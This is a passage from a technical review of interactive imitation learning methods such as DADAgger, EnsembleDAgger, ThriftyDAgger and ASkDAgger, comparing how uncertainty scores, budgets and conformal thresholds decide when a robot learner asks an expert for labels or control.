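The results for α = 0.1 are also contradictory. In the table, random selection succeeded in 40 per cent of runs and dropout selection with 10 passes in none. In the text, Haridas and colleagues write that random selection failed entirely at this setting, while their method sometimes converged. Two swapped entries in the table would explain the conflict, but this can't be checked from the paper. If the table is right, the two dropout settings together succeeded in three runs out of ten and random selection in two out of five, so selecting by disagreement had no visible benefit at the smallest budget, where careful selection should matter most. Successful runs at this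 setting often needed nine or ten rounds, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more time.

Even if the dropout score reliably beat random selection, that would not prove that it finds missing data, because it may simply favour large actions. An informative control would be to label the frames with the largest predicted steering angles, which takes a single pass. If that did equally well, dropout variance would be using more computation than necessary to find bends.

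### HalfCheetah, and a dataset built from nothing

On HalfCheetah, every setting of DADAgger ended up with about the same reward as plain DAgger, even when the expert labelled only 10 per cent of the visited states. None of the policies, including DAgger's, matched the expert. About nine in ten labels were therefore unnecessary, but this doesn't show that variance identified the useful ones. Haridas and colleagues planned a random baseline for this task, but they don't mention how it performed when they discuss the results.

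A third experiment used the race track again but started with no data. With α at 0.1, DADAgger needed about 50 rounds and collected 746 labelled examples. A network trained once on these examples could drive the track, but one trained only on the first experiment's 1,139 starting examples could not. The smaller dataset also had the most even mix of steering actions, including sharp turns.

With one label for every ten visited states, collecting 746 labels would take about 7,500 steps of driving, or roughly 150 per round. The method saves the expert's time by using simulator time, and Haridas and colleagues acknowledge that DADAgger does not reduce the number of runs. The number of runs matters little in a game, but 50 attempts by an untrained real car would be expensive. They also found that the original 1,139 examples were more balanced than the datasets from their first experiment, so balance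 alone does not make a dataset good. To attribute the result to the dropout score, they would have to compare the 746 examples with an equal number chosen at random over the same 50 rounds.

### Why random selection is hard to beat

Neighbouring frames of a run are nearly alike, so a label for one frame is also useful for the next. Haridas and colleagues suggest this as the reason why random selection always succeeded at α = 0.4. Suppose the learner makes a mistake that lasts ten frames. If each frame has probability α of getting a label, the probability that the expert labels none of the ten is (1 − α)¹⁰:

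| α | Average gap between labels | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 frames | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 5 frames | 11% |
| 0.1 | 10 frames | 35% |

Random selection therefore begins to miss important events when the gap between labels approaches the length of those events. A good score can help when labels are sparser than that. The labelling rate at which random selection starts to fail depends on the frame rate and on how long mistakes last, so an α of 0.2 isn't directly comparable across simulators.

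Random selection also preserves the proportions in which the learner meets its states. This makes it possible to prove a guarantee, as Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, did for an algorithm called STAGGER. In each round, the current policy performs the task, the expert labels one randomly drawn state from the run, and the learner updates at once. After N labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's is at most

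uT × (ln B + 2 ln(1/δ)) / N

where T is the number of steps in a run, B is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and u is again the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 1, T = 1,000, a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 labels, the gap is at most about 2. The proof assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and that one of the B policies copies the expert perfectly.

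Selecting the top fraction loses this guarantee. The proof assumes that the labelled states are a fair sample of the visited ones, but states with low scores are never selected. An engineer could correct for unequal chances of selection by giving rarely selected states more weight in training, but this only works if every state has some chance of being selected.

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots, with runs of 1,000 steps. On several of them it matched or beat behavioural cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. One label per 1,000-step run corresponds to α = 0.001, far below the settings at which random selection failed on the race track. But STAGGER updates the learner after every label, so the next label comes from a run by a slightly better policy. DADAgger's random baseline had only ten rounds, which may have hurt it as much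 as the shortage of labels.

An earlier comparison also favoured random selection. Budnarain, Ferreira Pinto Junior and Kogan (2019), in *RadGrad*, asked the expert at a random 30 per cent of steps and let the robot carry out the expert's answer. Their other methods included DAgger and SafeDAgger, which calls the expert when a second network predicts a large error. They measured how far each policy's reward fell short of the expert's in two simulated tasks:

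| Method | Reacher: labels | Reacher: shortfall | Hopper: labels | Hopper: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 3,750 | 0.41 | 42,682 | 1,890 |
| SafeDAgger | 1,424 | 1.67 | 60,094 | 3,547 |
| Random | 1,343 | 0.56 | 24,025 | 1,892 |

Random selection almost matched DAgger with far fewer labels and clearly beat SafeDAgger on both tasks. The smallest shortfall on Hopper, 606, came from a rule that chose by coin flip at every step between random selection and a predicted-error score. But Budnarain and colleagues trained only one agent per method, so any of these results could be due to a lucky run. They also didn't test ensemble or dropout variance as a score. Still, their advice that new selection methods should have to beat random selection is sound, because random selection takes almost no computation.

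### One bend can take the whole budget

DADAgger scores all the states before the expert labels any of them. Suppose a run of 1,000 frames contains a bend of 100 frames in which the variance is 0.09, and a 50-frame stretch on the verge where it is 0.04. In the remaining 850 frames it is 0.0002. With a budget of 100 labels, the average allocation under three rules is:

| Rule | Bend | Verge | Elsewhere |
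|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 10 | 5 | 85 |
| Random, in proportion to variance | 74.6 | 22.8 | 2.6 |

The first rule uses all 100 labels on frames from the bend, so the learner gets no help on the verge. In a linear ensemble, one label removes the disagreement about every state that lies in the same new direction. If this is true of the frames in the bend, and the labels contain no noise, the other 99 labels add nothing.

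A later round may correct the omission. After retraining, an ensemble should agree more about the bend, so the verge moves to the top of the ranking. But dropout variance may not fall after labelling, in which case the bend can rank first again. Some concentration of labels can be useful, and a hard bend may well be worth ten labels, though probably not 100. In *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) called the expert when a state looked unfamiliar. On their race track, most of these calls came at a few difficult places where the learner was struggling early in training, such as an obstacle just after a ramp.

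For an image classification experiment in *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) made three slightly noisy copies of every image in a collection of handwritten digits. They then selected, ten at a time, the images with the highest mutual information scores, computed from dropout passes. This gave worse results than choosing images at random, because the batches filled up with copies.

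Their remedy, BatchBALD, scores the batch as a whole:

batch score = entropy of all the labels together − average entropy of the labels within one dropout pass

If two images are copies, the answer to one largely reveals the answer to the other, so the second adds little to the first term. The algorithm builds the batch one image at a time, always adding the image that raises the joint score most. This guarantees at least 63 per cent of the best possible score. On the original digits without copies, BatchBALD typically needed 200 labels to reach 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 250 when choosing the images with the highest individual scores.

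An analogous score exists for steering angles if we treat the predictions as Gaussian. Suppose the ensemble variance in a state is 0.22 and the noise in the expert's label has a variance of 0.05. The first label then provides ½ log₂(1 + 0.22/0.05) = 1.22 bits. A second label adds only 0.43 bits if it comes from a state where the members differ in exactly the same way, but another 1.22 bits if the state has the same variance and an unrelated pattern of disagreement. The calculation compares the same members across states, so a dropout version has to reuse the same N masks for every state. A small ensemble also limits the method, because five members can disagree in mutually unrelated ways in at most four states, which is too few to plan a batch of 100.

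Computing time is the main obstacle to using BatchBALD. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, timed it on a pool of 10,000 images. Selecting ten images took over nine minutes and selecting 500 took more than eight hours, while picking the images with the highest individual scores took 0.2 seconds. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, offer a faster approximation for large batches. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) comes from a neighbouring field, in which a robot learns what people want from their choices between pairs of behaviours. It uses determinantal point processes, which draw random sets in which similar items rarely appear together.

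Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues propose an alternative that needs only one extra line of code. It draws states at random with probability proportional to scoreᵝ, instead of taking the highest scores. Very large values of β reproduce selection of the top fraction, and β = 0 gives purely random selection. These are the two rules that Haridas and colleagues compared. The last row of the table above uses β = 1. On the digits with copies, this kind of sampling came close to BatchBALD's accuracy. It works because current scores predict later scores poorly. As labels came in, the ranking of the images drifted away from the original one, most strongly among the images with the highest scores. DADAgger would be easy to change in this way, but the evidence comes from classifying fixed collections of images, where the learner's mistakes do not affect which images it receives.

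### Spreading the expert's effort across failures

*DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) tested a related idea in imitation learning. After each practice round, a program groups the learner's failures by features such as the object's position and the stage of the task. It chooses one of the largest groups and asks the expert for a full demonstration aimed at that kind of failure. The expert gives 20 demonstrations in total, and the learner retrains after each one.

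To see what the grouping contributes, they removed it and requested a correction for the failure on which the policy's own loss was highest. In another version, they picked a failure at random. They also ran DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, which call the expert during a run. The final success rates, in per cent, were:

| How the system chose demonstrations | Grid navigation | Pushing a block | Opening a door |
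|---|---|---|---|
| Random failure | 89.1 | 82.3 | 80.0 |
| DropoutDAgger | 88.4 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 88.8 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| Failure with the highest loss | 89.1 | 92.0 | 81.8 |
| Grouped failures | 91.3 | 96.1 | 88.6 |

Grouping beat the highest-loss rule on all three tasks, by 2.2 to 6.8 points. This is probably because the highest-loss rule kept returning to the same kind of failure from one round to the next, which BatchBALD would not prevent. Near-copies within a batch cannot explain the gain, because the learner retrained after every demonstration. Khanal and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because they tried each change in only three settings. Their grouping also relies on exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate.

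The first three rows compare disagreement with random choice, but only indirectly, because the random version chose among failed runs rather than among all visited states. The two disagreement methods did slightly worse than random choice in the grid and 1.8 to 3.6 points better on the robot tasks. These gains could easily be noise, since the disagreement methods had standard errors of 1.5 to 4.9 points on those tasks.

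Among other recent studies, Li and Zhang selected states at random but did not test a disagreement score, while *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) compares its method with EnsembleDAgger but not with random selection. Khanal and colleagues did include STAGGER in the grid task, where it scored 89.1 per cent from images and 85.7 from coordinates, against 88.8 and 86.2 for EnsembleDAgger. But the expert provides single actions for STAGGER and whole demonstrations for the other methods, so similar scores don't mean similar effort. Researchers also use ensembles to choose new demonstrations for vision-language-action policies, which are large robot policies that turn images and a written instruction into movements (*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller,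 Bloße and colleagues, 2026). The five-seed experiment on the race track remains the most direct evidence on which visited states to label.

### A fixed fraction never tapers off

With α at 0.1 and runs of 1,000 steps, DADAgger requests 100 labels in every round, although the learner may drive badly in the first and perfectly in the last. It requests labels for the most disputed tenth of states even if the policies agree almost exactly on all of them. The allocation is even worse if a crash ends the run, because a learner that crashes after 200 frames gets 20 labels, while one that finishes a 1,000-frame lap gets 100.

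Firouzkouhi and colleagues avoid this by setting a threshold once. Their algorithm, CRSAIL, also waits until the run is over, but it scores each state by its distance to the fifth-nearest state the expert has labelled. For a simulated double pendulum, they set the threshold low enough that about 93 per cent of the states visited by the first policy would trigger a request. Over all of training, CRSAIL needed only 3.4 per cent as many labels as DAgger, because the learner spent more and more time near states the expert had labelled. EnsembleDAgger needed 10 per cent as many. On a hopping robot, CRSAIL needed 37 per cent as many labels as DAgger, and EnsembleDAgger needed 86 per cent.

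They also found that recomputing the threshold from the states each new policy visits largely removed the decline in requests, because the threshold then fell along with the distances. A fixed α has the same effect, since it amounts to setting a new threshold after every run. Even with a fixed threshold, CRSAIL can request labels for near-identical states from a single run, because it measures all the distances before it receives any of that run's labels.

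Haridas and colleagues suggest that future work replace α with an absolute measure of uncertainty. A fixed threshold works poorly with dropout variance because the variance may not fall after labelling, and the learner could then keep requesting labels in the same region indefinitely. Biré and colleagues set their thresholds, including the one for ensemble disagreement, at a multiple of the average score on the training data and recomputed them before each new session. This adjusts for changes in the overall scale of the variance, and requests can still decline as the visited states become more like the training data.

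## Asking for the expert during a run

An algorithm can also use disagreement during a run to decide whether the learner or the expert acts next. Menda and colleagues published two early rules for this, DropoutDAgger in 2017 and EnsembleDAgger in 2018. They designed both to keep the run safe while the learner practised. Both rules require the expert throughout the run, so neither by itself reduces the number of labels needed.

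### Counting dropout passes near the expert's action

In DropoutDAgger, the learner's network produces N actions for the current state, each from a separate dropout pass. If at least a fraction p of them lie within a distance τ of the expert's action, the learner acts, using the average of all N actions. Otherwise the expert acts.

For HalfCheetah, a grid search set DropoutDAgger's distance limit τ to 0.3 and the share of passes that must fall within it, p, to 0.6. Suppose we apply these values to a steering decision where the expert's angle is 0.10. Seven of ten passes give 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, and the other three all give 0.90. Seven passes are within 0.3 of the expert's angle, and 0.7 is more than 0.6, so the learner steers. But the ten passes average 0.41, which is 0.31 from the expert's angle, so SafeDAgger*, which compares the learner's action directly with the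 expert's, would have rejected this action at the same limit. DropoutDAgger allows it because its rule limits how many passes can fall outside τ but doesn't limit how far they shift the average.

At extreme settings, the rule reduces to simpler methods. Without dropout, all passes are identical and the rule becomes SafeDAgger*. When τ is zero, the expert almost always acts, as in behavioural cloning. When p is zero, the learner always acts and the expert only supplies labels.

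Menda and colleagues measured safety by the reward that the expert and learner earned together, and learning by the reward the learner earned alone. On HalfCheetah, DropoutDAgger's joint reward matched the expert's, while plain DAgger's and SafeDAgger*'s were lower. The learner improved at a similar rate under all three. When Menda and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the learner's observations but not to the expert's, all the learners did worse. Of the methods that let the learner act, only DropoutDAgger maintained its joint reward.

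In the other test, a simulated car had to leave a square room, 100 metres on a side, through an exit 20 metres wide. The expert knew the car's exact position, while the learner had only 100 very noisy distance measurements. DropoutDAgger kept the car safe and trained the best learner. SafeDAgger* also kept the car safe, but its learner improved less. When the researchers lowered τ or raised p, learning slowed to the level of behavioural cloning, presumably because the expert did most of the driving.

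The HalfCheetah comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. The grid search gave SafeDAgger* a limit of 0.6 and DropoutDAgger a tighter limit of 0.3, so the difference in joint reward may come from the limit instead of dropout. Running SafeDAgger* at 0.3 would have separated the two effects. Every method used the same number of labels, because the expert labelled each visited state no matter who acted in it.

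### Doubt and discrepancy

EnsembleDAgger separates the two things that DropoutDAgger mixes. The learner acts only if its average action is close to the expert's and the members of the ensemble agree:

‖average action − expert's action‖² ≤ τ

variance of the members' actions ≤ χ

Menda and colleagues call the upper condition the discrepancy rule and the lower one the doubt rule. They justify the doubt rule by arguing that experts usually avoid danger, so states unlike the demonstrations are more likely to be close to danger, where a small error can cause a failure. Ideally, the permitted discrepancy would shrink as doubt grows, and the two fixed limits are a simple approximation of that.

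They also suggest that the method saves queries, because the algorithm needs to compare the learner's action with the expert's only where doubt is low. But the expert acts where doubt is high, so the full rule uses an expert action at every step. The learner could act unsupervised only if the doubt rule were used without the discrepancy check, and even then the experiments recorded a label for every visited state.

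The first comparison of the two rules used a pendulum whose state consists of an angle and an angular speed. The expert was a control formula, and the learner was an ensemble of ten networks. Before each run, a search adjusted χ and τ until both rules would let the learner act in the same share of a grid covering the state space. Under the doubt rule, the permitted states formed a region around the labelled ones. The learner steered the pendulum to the edge of that region, and then the expert took over. Under the discrepancy rule, the permitted states were scattered, and some were dangerous, because even a poorly fitted learner matches the expert in some states by chance. After three rounds, the learner trained under the doubt rule could bring the pendulum to its target from far more starting states than the one trained under the discrepancy rule.

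This comparison slightly disadvantages the discrepancy rule. The grid includes states that the pendulum never visits, where permission to act is useless. Much of the discrepancy rule's allowance went to such states, so the learner got fewer chances to act along the pendulum's path.

A further test with fixed thresholds avoids this problem. Over 30 repetitions of six rounds each, no run under the doubt rule (χ = 0.001) left the region from which the expert could recover. Some runs under the discrepancy rule did, at both τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05. The tighter setting failed less often, but the learner also learned less. The doubt rule let the learner act in a much smaller part of the state space than either discrepancy setting, yet the learner improved faster. Zero failures in 30 repetitions is still weak evidence of safety, since it is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10 per cent in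 any one round.

HalfCheetah was a harder test, with 18 numbers in each observation. Menda and colleagues tried five thresholds for each rule and trained 100 times with each. Strict thresholds keep the joint reward high but expose the learner to fewer of its own mistakes. Across the range of thresholds, the learner did better under the doubt rule than under the other rule for the same loss of joint reward. Applying both limits together always kept the joint reward higher than either did alone, but the learner did slightly better than under the doubt rule in only one of the five combinations they tried.

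The disagreement score needs no expert action, yet it beat the discrepancy rule, which used the expert's true action in every state. But the experiment concerns when the learner should act. The expert labelled every state, so the experiment doesn't show which states are worth labelling. The doubt rule also doesn't limit the learner's error in familiar states, some of which may be dangerous.

### When a person decides

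HG-DAgger lets the human driver decide when to take and return control. The learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe and turns the wheel. The person then keeps control until they press a button to give it back. Only the states visited while the person has control get labels, so every label comes from someone who is actually steering the car. But someone has to watch the whole run, and Kelly and colleagues add that the method is unsuitable where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

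They used ensemble disagreement to assess the finished policy. Each time the expert took over during training, a computer logged the ensemble's disagreement, measured as the length of the vector of variances of the action's components. After training, they set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of the logged values, recorded when the learner most resembled the final policy. With 40 takeovers, for example, they would average the last ten values.

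In simulation, they started the final policy in states below and above this threshold. The starting speeds and angles came from the same narrow ranges in both groups. The results, converted to rates per kilometre, were:

| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

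The departure rates probably make the score look better than it is. Starting positions ranged up to 6 metres either side of the median, on a road with two 3-metre lanes, so some cars may have started off the road. Ensemble members would probably disagree there, and a departure would be unavoidable. The collision rates should be less affected, so their twelvefold difference is more convincing.

Kelly and colleagues mapped doubt around the car for 40 random arrangements of obstacles. The learned threshold separated free road from obstacles and verges almost as well as the best possible threshold. A slightly higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, so an engineer who guesses the threshold has little room for error.

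They planned to use such a threshold to switch controllers automatically, but an average is a questionable choice. If the logged values are spread evenly around it, the person took over at a lower level of doubt in half of the cases, and an automatic switch would have come too late in those cases. The log also doesn't record doubt at the moments when the person let the learner continue, so it can't be used to calculate how often the switch would call the expert unnecessarily.

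### A budget for takeovers

ThriftyDAgger replaces the hand-picked threshold with a budget. The engineer chooses the share of time steps in which the robot may ask for help, such as 1 per cent. The algorithm sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores in states the learner has visited, and recalculates it after every run.

Hoque and colleagues combine two scores, novelty and risk. Novelty is the variance of the actions across five networks trained on bootstrap samples. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the learner will finish the task from the current state. A separate network estimates this chance after training on earlier runs and a test for whether the robot has reached the goal. The expert takes over if either score exceeds its threshold. Each threshold is set to allow as many takeovers as the engineer specified, so the two together can trigger up to twice that number.

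Control returns to the learner under stricter conditions:

- the squared discrepancy must be below its average over the states the expert has visited;
- the risk must be below the median of its past values.

Checking the discrepancy at this point requires no extra work from the expert, who is already acting. The gap between the conditions for taking and returning control prevents frequent switching. With a single threshold, a score that hovers around it would pass control back and forth every few steps. LazyDAgger had already introduced such a gap, using the discrepancy alone.

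Switches are worth avoiding because each takeover adds a switching delay to the burden, which the first section defined as C × (L + I). This equals the number of takeovers times the delay of a switch, plus the total number of expert actions.

In the main simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg, and in a second task it had to stack one block on another. A person steered the arm by keyboard, first for 30 demonstrations and then whenever a method triggered a takeover during 10,000 further steps. The table gives the number of takeovers and new labels in those steps, and the share of 100 subsequent test runs in which the robot succeeded alone. The number of new labels is the published total minus the demonstration labels.

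| Method | Ring: takeovers | Ring: labels | Ring: success | Blocks: takeovers | Blocks: labels | Blocks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% | 574 | 2,710 | 3% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% | 85 | 1,263 | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% | 201 | 2,858 | 56% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 87 | 936 | 49% | 109 | 841 | 31% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 60 | 2,555 | 49% | 37 | 1,922 | 8% |
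| ThriftyDAgger, both | 84 | 4,153 | 73% | 153 | 4,196 | 52% |

The budget was 1 per cent, yet the expert controlled the arm for 42 per cent of the steps in the ring task, because the budget limits only how often the robot asks, not how long the expert then has to stay. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger burdened the expert less than SafeDAgger only if a switch takes longer than about ten steps. It was more of a burden than LazyDAgger however long a switch takes, because it used slightly more takeovers and four times as many labels, though it trained a better robot.

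Removing either score reduced success on the ring from 73 to 49 per cent, and Hoque and colleagues conclude that both are critical. But removing the risk score also shortened the average takeover from 49 actions to 11 and cut the number of new labels by more than three quarters. Much of the benefit of the risk score may therefore come from keeping the expert in control for longer, which an engineer could arrange without estimating risk.

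Per label, disagreement was the better signal. The version using disagreement alone matched the version using risk alone on the ring task with little more than a third of the labels. On the blocks, it succeeded about four times as often with fewer than half of the labels. Its labels were also more useful than ordinary demonstrations, since a policy cloned from 45 demonstrations, with 1,317 extra labels, succeeded on the ring only 24 per cent of the time. But none of these methods chose takeovers at random, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of using disagreement from the benefit of labelling the learner's own states.

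Hoque and colleagues also let the trained robot call for help during 20 test runs of the ring task. It succeeded in all 20 using both the novelty and risk scores, in 18 using novelty alone and in 12 using risk alone. The sample is small, but the results suggest that disagreement is also useful after training for deciding when to ask for help.

On a physical surgical robot that had to thread a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 runs and HG-DAgger in 10. The two methods used similar numbers of new labels, 347 and 301 respectively. A difference of two runs means little, so the results indicate that the robot's own requests for help were about as useful as interventions chosen by a person watching it.

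### Three robots and a card game

A user study tested what frequent switching does to people. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task, for 350 steps under each method and in random order. Between requests, they played a memory game in which they had to find matching pairs of cards. Under HG-DAgger they had no time for cards because they had to watch all three robots. The averages per participant were:

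| Method | Takeovers | Expert actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Time spent steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – | 533 s |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 s |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 s |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 s |

With a switching delay of ten steps, the burden is 455 steps for SafeDAgger, 320 for LazyDAgger and 258 for ThriftyDAgger. Participants reported more frustration and mental load with SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger than with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger. They felt that the robot kept asking for help in very similar states with SafeDAgger, as one would expect with a single threshold.

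ThriftyDAgger completed 80 per cent more tasks than the next best methods, and the gap of about four tasks is large compared with the standard deviation of roughly two between participants. The study supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the ensemble contributed, because every participant used the version of ThriftyDAgger with both scores. Participants rated LazyDAgger, which has no ensemble, about as tolerable as ThriftyDAgger, so long, infrequent takeovers probably made the difference to their comfort.

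### Why thresholds go stale

Retraining changes what a given score means. Suppose a variance limit of 0.05 catches nine out of ten of the learner's mistakes in the first round. New labels then make the ensemble members more alike, including in states where they are still wrong. If most of the remaining mistakes now have a variance of around 0.03, the same limit misses them. The learner asks for the expert less often, but an engineer who sees only the scores cannot tell whether it has improved or the variance has fallen even in states where it is still wrong.

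A quantile adjusts to the shrinking scale, but it also keeps the rate of requests about the same once the learner has become good, just as DADAgger does when it labels a fixed fraction of every run. A smaller problem is timing. In the procedure Hoque and colleagues published, the algorithm recalculates the thresholds after each run and then retrains the policy, so the thresholds are always based on the previous version of the policy.

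To set a threshold that follows the learner's actual mistakes, the algorithm needs to find out whether the learner was right. Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, get this information by having the robot show its plan whenever it asks for help. The plan might be a point in a camera image where the robot intends to pick something up, and another where it will put it down. The expert approves the plan or demonstrates a better one. The engineer sets a target, for instance that the robot should ask about 90 per cent of its faulty plans. The algorithm then finds the threshold like this:

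1. It takes the most recent decisions, going back far enough to include a minimum number of known mistakes.
2. It fits a straight line to the uncertainty scores over successive updates of the policy, and uses the line to shift older scores to the current level.
3. From the expert's verdicts, it estimates the probability of a mistake at each level of uncertainty.
4. For each decision the expert did not see, it draws a verdict at random with that probability.
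5. It chooses the threshold that would have met the target. It repeats steps 4 and 5 several times and keeps the median threshold.

The robot also asks about a small share of cases chosen at random, so that the expert sees some of its confident decisions. This sets a minimum rate of requests. If the robot asks at random in 20 per cent of cases, it will on average ask about at least 20 per cent of its mistakes.

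Luijkx and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 16 dropout passes. They also ran it without the shift in step 2, and without the invented verdicts in step 4. The share of mistakes the system asked about was:

| Target | Full method | Without the shift | Without invented verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.7% | 44.8% | 23.6% |
| 70% | 69.5% | 65.5% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 62.8% |

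Ignoring the change in scale lost 2 to 5 percentage points, with most of that loss early in training, when uncertainty falls fastest. Ignoring the decisions the expert never saw lost 26 to 35 points. The expert mostly sees uncertain decisions, so nearly all the recorded mistakes have high scores, and the threshold ends up too high to catch mistakes with lower scores. A rule fitted only to its own queries has this problem however often the engineer updates it. The log of takeovers in HG-DAgger is less affected because a person chose those moments without looking at the score.

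The results for the 90 per cent target imply that the system also asked about roughly 45 per cent of the digits it had classified correctly. To avoid these false alarms without missing more mistakes, the system needs a score that better separates mistakes from correct decisions, because a better threshold rule doesn't improve the score itself.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal methods set thresholds with a mathematical guarantee. In the simplest version, an engineer collects 99 of the learner's known mistakes, sorts them by score and puts the threshold for asking at the tenth lowest. If the next mistake comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps around the sorted scores. Ten of those gaps lie below the threshold, so the robot has a 10 per cent chance of failing to ask about the mistake. The guarantee holds for any score,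 from an ensemble or elsewhere, but if the score is useless, the robot also asks about 90 per cent of its correct actions.

The assumption that the next mistake resembles the earlier ones is hard to satisfy here, because retraining changes the scores, a new policy visits new states, and each takeover changes the rest of the run. The 99 mistakes must also be separate events, since 99 frames of a single skid are little more than one example.

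A version for changing data adjusts the threshold at every step. Here q is the width of a margin around the learner's action, and a miss means that the expert's action falls outside it:

new q = q + γ × (miss − α)

The miss counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, α is the target share of misses, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, every miss widens the margin by 0.009 and every hit narrows it by 0.001. The margin can only hold steady if one step in ten is a miss. Adding up the changes over T steps gives

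share of misses − α = (final q − initial q) / (γT)

If q has grown by 0.5, the share of misses is 5 percentage points above the target after 1,000 steps, but only half a point above it after 10,000. As long as q stays within bounds, this works without any assumption about where the states come from, so it still works after retraining.

But the update needs the expert's action at every step, which selective querying is meant to avoid. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, by Zhao and colleagues (2024), extends the approach to occasional feedback by modelling how likely the expert is to respond at each step. The algorithm makes each update larger when feedback is rare. If the expert answers one step in five, it multiplies the change by five, so the average change stays the same. The robot asks for help when the calibrated margin becomes too wide.

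This correction works only if the probability of feedback is known and greater than zero in every state. A robot that asks only when its uncertainty is above a threshold breaks this condition, because the expert never responds in states below the threshold. Occasional random queries, like those in ASkDAgger, would fix this.

The guarantee also covers only the long-run share of steps on which the expert's action falls outside the margin, not crashes. A learner could meet a 10 per cent target while being wrong on every bend, provided it was right on the straights. The calculation calibrates the discrepancy between the learner's action and the expert's. An ensemble can help set the margin's width in each state, but the guarantee does not depend on having one.

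### Requests for help without an ensemble

Recent methods still ask the expert at uncertain moments, but often without an ensemble. In its robot experiments, ASkDAgger used the entropy of a single network's prediction. In its digit test, it made 16 dropout passes but scored uncertainty as one minus the highest average probability. This score mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, because it is high when every pass gives the same two digits a 50 per cent chance each, even though the passes agree perfectly.

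Luijkx and colleagues compared ASkDAgger with SafeDAgger and their own version of ThriftyDAgger on simulated tasks in which a robot picks up objects named in a written instruction. ASkDAgger did equally well or better with far fewer expert demonstrations. The comparison provides little evidence about ensemble disagreement, because their version of ThriftyDAgger measured novelty by average entropy over five dropout passes instead of variance between ensemble members.

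The savings also depend on what counts as effort. ASkDAgger replaces many demonstrations with approvals, and it lets the expert reuse some failed attempts by changing the instruction to fit what the robot did. If an approval takes as much effort as a demonstration, the advantage on familiar objects mostly disappears. In an engine assembly test with a real robot arm, an approval took 3.7 seconds of the expert's attention and a demonstration took 7.0 seconds. With the time the robot needed to compute and carry out its plan, the totals were about 37 and 40 seconds. Luijkx and colleagues designed the method for decisions at this pace, and it would not suit a car that needs five steering commands a second.

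Training several copies of a vision-language-action policy takes a lot of compute, and a single copy already produces probabilities that a program can examine. In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) study π₀-FAST, a policy that generates movements as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. A separate program, INSIGHT, uses features such as the entropy and log-probability of each token to predict whether the robot needs help. INSIGHT uses neither an ensemble nor dropout, but unlike ensemble disagreement, it has to learn from examples marked with whether the robot needed help or whether the attempt failed.

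The policy started with a success rate of 59.8 per cent over ten simulated tasks. On five tasks where it did badly, the policy ran until INSIGHT first flagged a state. The simulator was then reset to that state, and an expert recorded a demonstration of finishing the task from there. Retraining on these recordings together with the old data raised the success rate to 72.4 per cent. The same number of new demonstrations from the normal starting positions gave only 60.2 per cent. Each policy had 500 test runs, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

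Karli and Fitzgerald also tried recording a demonstration from every flagged state in a run. This took more demonstrations and gave 68.4 per cent, not significantly different from the 72.4 per cent with only the first flagged state. They suggest that the first flag may mark the point where the run begins to go wrong, so one demonstration from there covers the rest of the task. If so, asking the expert once during a run would work as well as asking at every flag.

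Karli and Fitzgerald's comparison shows that the expert's time was better used in the middle of the learner's runs than at the start. It doesn't show that uncertainty was useful for choosing the moments, because demonstrations from random points in the same runs might have worked just as well. Resetting their simulator to a random state from each run and recording the same number of demonstrations would test this.

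## What more ensemble members or more dropout passes cost

An ensemble of M policies needs M times the training, memory and scoring of a single policy. Dropout needs only one trained network, but a computer has to run it N times on every state it scores. Suppose a learner goes through ten rounds and visits 1,000 states in each:

| | 5 ensemble members | 25 dropout passes |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs over ten rounds | 50 | 10 |
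| Forward passes to score one round | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Forward passes to score ten rounds | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Networks in memory during scoring | 5 | 1 |

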